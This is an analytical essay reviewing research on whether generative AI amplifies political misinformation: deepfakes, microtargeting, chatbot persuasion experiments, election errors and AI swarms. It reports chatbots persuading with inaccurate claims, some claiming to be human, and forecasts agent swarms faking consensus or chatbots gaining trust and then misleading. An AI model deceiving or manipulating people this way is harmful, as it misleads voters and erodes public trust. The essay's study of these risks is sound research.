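Acerbi and colleagues report that increasing acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point does as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. Their formula gives about 1.6 points, but the difference hardly affects their conclusion.

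They don't state the ratio of 20 to 100, but it follows from the same formula. Suppose AI raises people's acceptance of reliable news by *a* percentage points and of misinformation by *b* points. The score falls only if *b*/*a* is greater than (1 − *m*)/*m*, where *m* is misinformation's share of the news. That threshold is 19 if the share is 5 per cent and 99 if it is 1 per cent.

The ratio therefore assumes that AI makes reliable news more appealing too. If *a* is zero, any gain for misinformation lowers the score, though not by much. In 2025 Simon and Altay did not repeat the ratio, and they conceded that cheap, polished content probably helps liars more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect.

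It also depends on how much misinformation people see. The figure of 1 to 5 per cent comes from studies that count visits to, or shares from, news sites known to be unreliable. It leaves out people's own posts, group chats and memes, and comes mostly from the United States and Europe. Jon Roozenbeek, a researcher at King's College London, told the Pulitzer Center that if misinformation means only fabricated news, "you don't really see it very much". A broader definition that included misleading but partly true stories would give a higher share, and at 10 per cent the threshold drops to 9.

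The score also gives every item the same weight regardless of harm, so a false report that a polling station has closed counts the same as a false story about a film star. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report could counter each false one, so that believing the truth does as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. This holds only if the true report reaches the same people in time.

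They also tested what would happen if accepting misinformation made people trust reliable news less. In the most extreme version, the score fell by about 20 points, a far bigger loss than any in the table, mostly because people rejected true stories. Even then, people remained more likely to accept reliable news than misinformation.

### Better fakes and the liar's dividend

Simon and Altay argue that propagandists don't need higher-quality fakes because crude ones already work. A propagandist can take a photograph out of context, slow down a video or simply say something false. Photoshop has made convincing forgeries possible for decades, but many propagandists don't bother with them because their audience cares more about the story than about how well the fake is made. The source also matters more than the quality. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC has far more influence than a flawless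 one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make people trust the stranger.

AI can, however, imitate someone voters already know. Yan and colleagues recount that in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Listeners who checked the source, as Mercier says people do, would have misidentified it if they relied on the voice. The quality of a fake can therefore affect its apparent source, because a good enough fake seems to come from the person it imitates. Simon and Altay admit that nobody yet knows whether realistic fakes that are easy to make will be more persuasive or will just make people suspicious of anything that looks too polished.

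The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a politician gains when the existence of good fakes makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that the tactic can work. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that the tactic doesn't depend on AI, and point out that Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape by 2017. They think a denial succeeds mainly when people already trust the person making it. Investigators can also check a denial by looking for witnesses or other footage of the same event.

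This reply works well for partisans, who need little help to believe their own side, but less well for everyone else. Teresa Weikmann and colleagues showed people in Germany a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, and found that they then considered media of all kinds less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. The experiment was small, used one short video and did not check whether the doubt lasted, but this kind of effect did the most damage in the simulation.

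### Messages written for one person

Microtargeting means using data about narrow groups or individuals to choose or write messages for them. It became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy whose influence on the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election was, in Simon and Altay's view, greatly exaggerated. A campaign could never afford to write a different message for every voter. Generative AI makes the writing cheap, but the campaign still has to pay to reach each person and compete for their attention. It also needs accurate data, and the data it can get is often out of date or illegal to use.

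Tailoring messages to individual readers may not make them much more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, write political messages. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not statistically significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that targeting by more attributes adds less benefit after the first few. Studies that report larger effects have often asked people to rate how persuasive a message seems, and people give high ratings to messages they already agree with.

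Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in 2023 that language models hold no direct information about their users, but this part of their argument is now out of date. By 2025, Simon and Altay were describing chatbots that remember a user's preferences and models that can guess where people live and what they do from what they write. They doubt that AI companies would let campaigns exploit this. They may be right, but this argument depends on the restraint of a few companies rather than on any limit to persuasion.

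Simon and Altay also doubt that AI companions will change people's politics, because even husbands and wives seldom change each other's. Couples tend to share their politics from the start, and there is little evidence that one partner persuades the other. This argument is in some tension with the claim in *The People's Choice* that personal contact persuades better than the media. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots have changed opinions in experiments, but note that the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots.

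### What experiments on real campaigns found

Later researchers, unlike those in Erie County, can withhold at least one part of a campaign from a control group, and Simon and Altay rely heavily on the results of such experiments.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined the results of 40 field experiments that compared voters contacted by campaigns with voters who were not contacted. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments, mostly to get better evidence on personal contact, and the average effect was again zero.

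Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters. The campaign showed 1,711,547 of them an average of 754 ads each. The ads' effects on turnout were small, differed between groups of voters, and were distinguishable from zero only because the experiment was so large.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the Facebook and Instagram feeds of some users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on what these people knew, how polarised they were, what they thought of the candidates, whether they saw the election as legitimate, or whether they voted.

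These are much better tests than anything available to Klapper, but each has a limitation. An average of zero can include campaigns that worked and campaigns that backfired. Aggarwal and colleagues measured whether people voted, but not whom they voted for. Allcott and colleagues removed both sides' ads at once, so they could have found the same result if the ads' effects had cancelled out, as in Zaller's account.

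None of the three tested disinformation or AI. Simon and Altay reason by analogy that if professionals with huge budgets can barely move voters, a propagandist with a text generator probably can't either. This is persuasive for a presidential race, in which most voters know what they think and have already seen hundreds of ads, but less persuasive for a local contest or a new issue, where Klapper himself expected the media to be effective. Viewers also know that an ad is trying to persuade them, while disinformation often hides who is behind it.

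### The elections of 2024

Simon, Altay and Mercier made their case before the busiest election year on record, so they could have been proved wrong. Simon and Altay later gathered counts from researchers, fact-checkers and the company Meta, and AI's share was small in all of them:

| What they counted | AI's share |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
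| Examples of election misinformation in the United States | About 6% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections worldwide | Under 1% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In South Africa, false headlines and old images were far more common than AI fakes, most of which were poorly made.

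In *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined how people had used AI in 78 cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. Half of the cases were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

The case that worried people most came earlier, in Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The pro-Russian candidate won. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain both the result and the recording's success. They may be right, but nobody can say how Slovaks would have voted without the recording.

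All these counts miss fakes that nobody recognised. A *WIRED* contributor made this objection in a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's post, saying that they had drawn conclusions from a tiny sample of known AI content. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls or turnout would have shown something odd. That rules out little more than a large shift, since one as small as DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute to Fox News would probably go unnoticed, and Simon and Altay themselves say that the evidence doesn't exclude subtle effects. Their better argument is that an undetected fake still has to find an audience and win its trust.

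Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. A small group consumes most misinformation, so a study of the whole public could find no effect even if that group had become much more extreme. Even if these people sought out misinformation because they already agreed with it, as Simon and Altay would say, it may still make them readier to act on their views, and a few violent people can do a lot of damage without changing an election result. Simon and Altay also warn that the focus on voters distracts from other harms, such as AI-made fake nudes that drive women out of public life.

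Most of the evidence comes from rich democracies, as all three researchers acknowledge. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* points to worse harm elsewhere: false information on Facebook may have facilitated genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and in India misinformation has been linked to at least two dozen killings. Simon and Altay answer that people in poorer or less free countries are not more gullible, and the 16-country study supports this, since it found similar psychological patterns everywhere. But they agree that protections such as a free press are often weaker in those countries.

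Other psychologists think the sceptics underrate the harm in rich countries too. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, by Tay, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2023), argues that recent events have shown how harmful misinformation can be, especially to health. Two of the studies it cites, by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues and by Andrey Simonov and colleagues, link Fox News programmes to riskier behaviour during the pandemic. Those findings count against the argument by Acerbi and colleagues that even alarming falsehoods about COVID-19 mostly seem to have minimal effects.

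Those viewers trusted the channel, and Mercier's theory predicts that persuasion can work in such cases. The studies are therefore better evidence of what could happen if people came to trust AI itself than of the effects of anonymous AI fakes. In a survey by Waqas Ejaz and colleagues (2024), only 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for political news and information. Simon and Altay expect that trust to grow as AI systems become more accurate and more people use them.

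## The case that AI escapes the old limits on persuasion

In a footnote to *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier mention that chatbots might pose as real people on social media, form relationships with many individuals at once, and then start feeding them misinformation. They called this "entirely speculative", but part of it no longer is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public.

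Critics of the sceptical view argue that these conversations differ in kind from the media that earlier researchers studied. A radio talk or an advert stays the same whatever the listener thinks of it, while a chatbot can ask why someone disagrees, answer that objection and then answer the next one. In this respect it is closer to the workmates and party workers of Erie County, whom Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought more persuasive than any newspaper. If the critics are right, the small effects found over decades of research on broadcasts and adverts may be a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots can be.

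### Conversations compared with written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported the largest test, a set of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 0–100 scale, exchanged messages with a language model instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version moved people 9.4 points further than a control group.

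Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of conversing with it. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5, a difference of three to four points. This supports the critics, but it also implies that the message alone shifted opinion by about seven points. Short messages in real campaigns have much smaller effects, so the survey setting probably inflates both figures.

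It is also unclear whether chatbots did better because they answered objections. A conversation contains more material than 200 words, and the amount of material mattered a lot. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Instructions based on "deep canvassing", a style of long and sympathetic doorstep conversation, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, although a chatbot without it can still respond to what a person types.

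Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model adds 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by using a second model to select its most promising replies. This weakens Simon and Altay's hope that AI companies will hold campaigns back, since a campaign may not need those companies' models.

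In a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change support for political candidates. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, more than political adverts usually achieve, even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

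The chatbots moved opponents of a candidate more than supporters. But someone who already rates Trump 95 out of 100 has little room to move up, and an opponent who moves up three points still opposes the candidate. The result may therefore not reverse the Erie County finding that reinforcement was common and conversion rare.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around the 2025 national elections, and in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The Massachusetts effects reached double digits. Klapper would have expected larger effects on this measure than on views of Trump, because most Americans had firm opinions about Trump and far fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

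### Adverts, debaters and canvassers

To show that AI changes politics, researchers have to compare it with what campaigns already do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in two experiments with 10,417 Americans, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks. Some of the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a newer model did no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

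That parity no longer held when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested later models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On the tuition question, the chatbots raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points, compared with about 6, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the human figure from their earlier experiment, with an adjustment.

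In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and people persuade, using 18,978 conversations in which participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, they reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

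When the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, it tied with them. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Debaters can answer objections too, so that ability can't explain the AI's lead over them. Its advantage seems to be that it can reply as a person does, but with far more material than a person could type.

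Even this explanation is disputed. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling models to use information did not change how persuasive they were overall. It made Anthropic's Claude more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT models much less so. Conversations full of sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, although the researchers did not assign those conversations at random.

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but in one, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with canvassers from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than switching parties, and the researchers list voting among the higher-stakes choices that still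 need testing.

All the follow-up surveys found that some of the effect survived and most of it did not:

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Varied by conversation | 36–42% of it left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2–3 points | About a third left after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
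| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The rows use different scales because Chen and colleagues counted people who supported a policy, while the other studies averaged ratings. The longest follow-up, at five to ten months, is the most informative. By then the AI's effect was small but still detectable, while the human persuaders' was not. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months.

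### Getting people to talk

The participants in these experiments were paid to take part. Outside a survey, somebody has to get voters to open the conversation, and Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what that would cost. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the share of people still persuaded five weeks later.

Each chatbot conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on the recruitment method. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, that is $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. The estimate for YouTube adverts is $100 per persuaded voter, assuming that each showing costs 5 cents and that an advert works only 1 per cent as well in real life as in a survey.

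The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of that 1 per cent, which was the lowest guess from 12 experts. The researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. At the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots lost as much of their effect outside the survey, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. "Persuaded" here means that someone came round on college tuition, not that they changed their vote.

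Adverts are also easier to scale up than chatbot conversations. When the researchers used adverts on Meta's platforms to offer people $1 to talk to the chatbot, 8,253 people saw the offer and 73 sent at least two messages. The survey company Prolific could supply willing participants, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

Better models don't remove this obstacle. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI, and think AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns than to transform them. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radio. Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this, and add that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

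The critics' best reply is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to. The company that runs a chatbot already has access to those conversations, which an outside campaign can't easily get.

### Whether the facts have to be true

If people check claims in the way Mercier describes, a chatbot that argues from facts should be more persuasive when its claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by checking 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and rated 81 per cent as accurate. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

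The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between how much a persuader got wrong and whether participants felt the persuader had lied. They cite other experiments in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

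A defender of Mercier could reply that nobody can check the AI's average of 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. People can judge whether a statistic is plausible, but they will accept a false one that is. In ordinary life an opponent or a journalist might later correct it. This is a fair defence of people's rationality, but it is less reassuring about disinformation, because somebody has to supply the correction.

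Most of the claims were accurate, so a chatbot can evidently change minds with a one-sided selection of true facts. Fox News similarly kept its viewers from learning some things by not reporting them. Researchers who measure the danger by counting false statements would miss this kind of influence.

Telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully prevent inaccurate claims. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai report that, across countries and models, chatbots made substantially more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

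### Voters who ask chatbots about elections

In 2025 Simon and Altay cited a figure of 7 per cent for people using generative AI for political news. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. In that poll, 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12 per cent to find out how to vote, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for.

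The American figure includes anyone who had looked up even one candidate, or meant to, while the 7 per cent refers to news, so the two figures don't show that use had tripled. Labow describes the American users as few, but one adult in ten is a large audience for advice on whom to vote for.

These people do not always get correct answers. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

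Such errors are misinformation but not disinformation, and they avoid most of the obstacles that Klapper described. Voters have no loyalty to a registration deadline, so they have no reason to resist a wrong date. The mistake could keep people from voting without changing their views. It probably affects few people. If the 12 per cent who turn to AI about how to vote asked one question each, fewer than 2 per cent of adults would get a wrong answer, and some of them would discover the error in time to vote.

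### Faking a consensus

AI might also influence people without winning any arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *Science* in 2026, warns of groups of AI agents that coordinate with each other, join online communities and behave like ordinary members. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated a message, but these agents would keep up distinct personalities and adapt to replies. They could make an opinion that almost nobody holds appear to be what everyone in the group thinks.

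Group norms, one of Klapper's mediating factors, usually protect people from persuasion, but fake group members would turn those norms into a means of persuading them. McKeachie's students moved towards their group's real position once they learned it. If half of a group's members are fake, people might misread its position and move towards one that the group never held.

So far this is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, finds that the components are emerging, including memory and the ability to keep a persona consistent, but that there is no proof that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. It distinguishes these swarms from sets of invented personas that human operators still largely direct.

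The tactic also may not work everywhere. Kelley and Volkart found that group norms had the most influence on people who valued their membership, and few people value the good opinion of anonymous accounts. The danger is probably greatest in communities whose members know each other only through what they post, and on issues so new that nobody is sure what the others think.

### If a few companies supply the answers

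Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign had equally good AI, power could pass to the companies that build it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The same concern applies to ordinary assistants. These companies probably have less power than newspaper editors to set the agenda, since the user normally chooses the subject, but they have more power over framing. Someone who asks one assistant about a ballot measure gets one selection of considerations, and in experiments, framing had its largest effects when people heard only one side.

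This resembles the unopposed propaganda that Klapper treated as a special case, but users still have opinions, friends and other sources of news, and several companies compete. Competition protects users only if the models lean in different directions, and there are some signs that they lean the same way. All four models in the second 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. But the difference could come from the participants, because the chatbots always argued against a person's existing view, so those arguing for the Democratic position talked to different people from those arguing for the Republican one.

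Those models were instructed to persuade, which ordinary assistants are not, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies in which everyday political exchanges with chatbots also shifted people's views. If the 10 per cent of Americans who use AI to decide their vote all got answers that leaned the same way, and each moved by the 2 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues found, the national result would shift by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, assuming a point of support is worth a point of vote share. The shift would be about 0.1 points if only a third of the effect lasted until election day.

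That is about the size of the effect that DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute to Fox News in 2000. The estimate is probably too high for assistants that aren't trying to persuade anyone, but it assumes only one conversation per voter, and people who rely on an assistant may consult it hundreds of times a year. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, so the possibility raised in the 2023 footnote, that a chatbot could earn someone's trust and then mislead them, remains largely untested.
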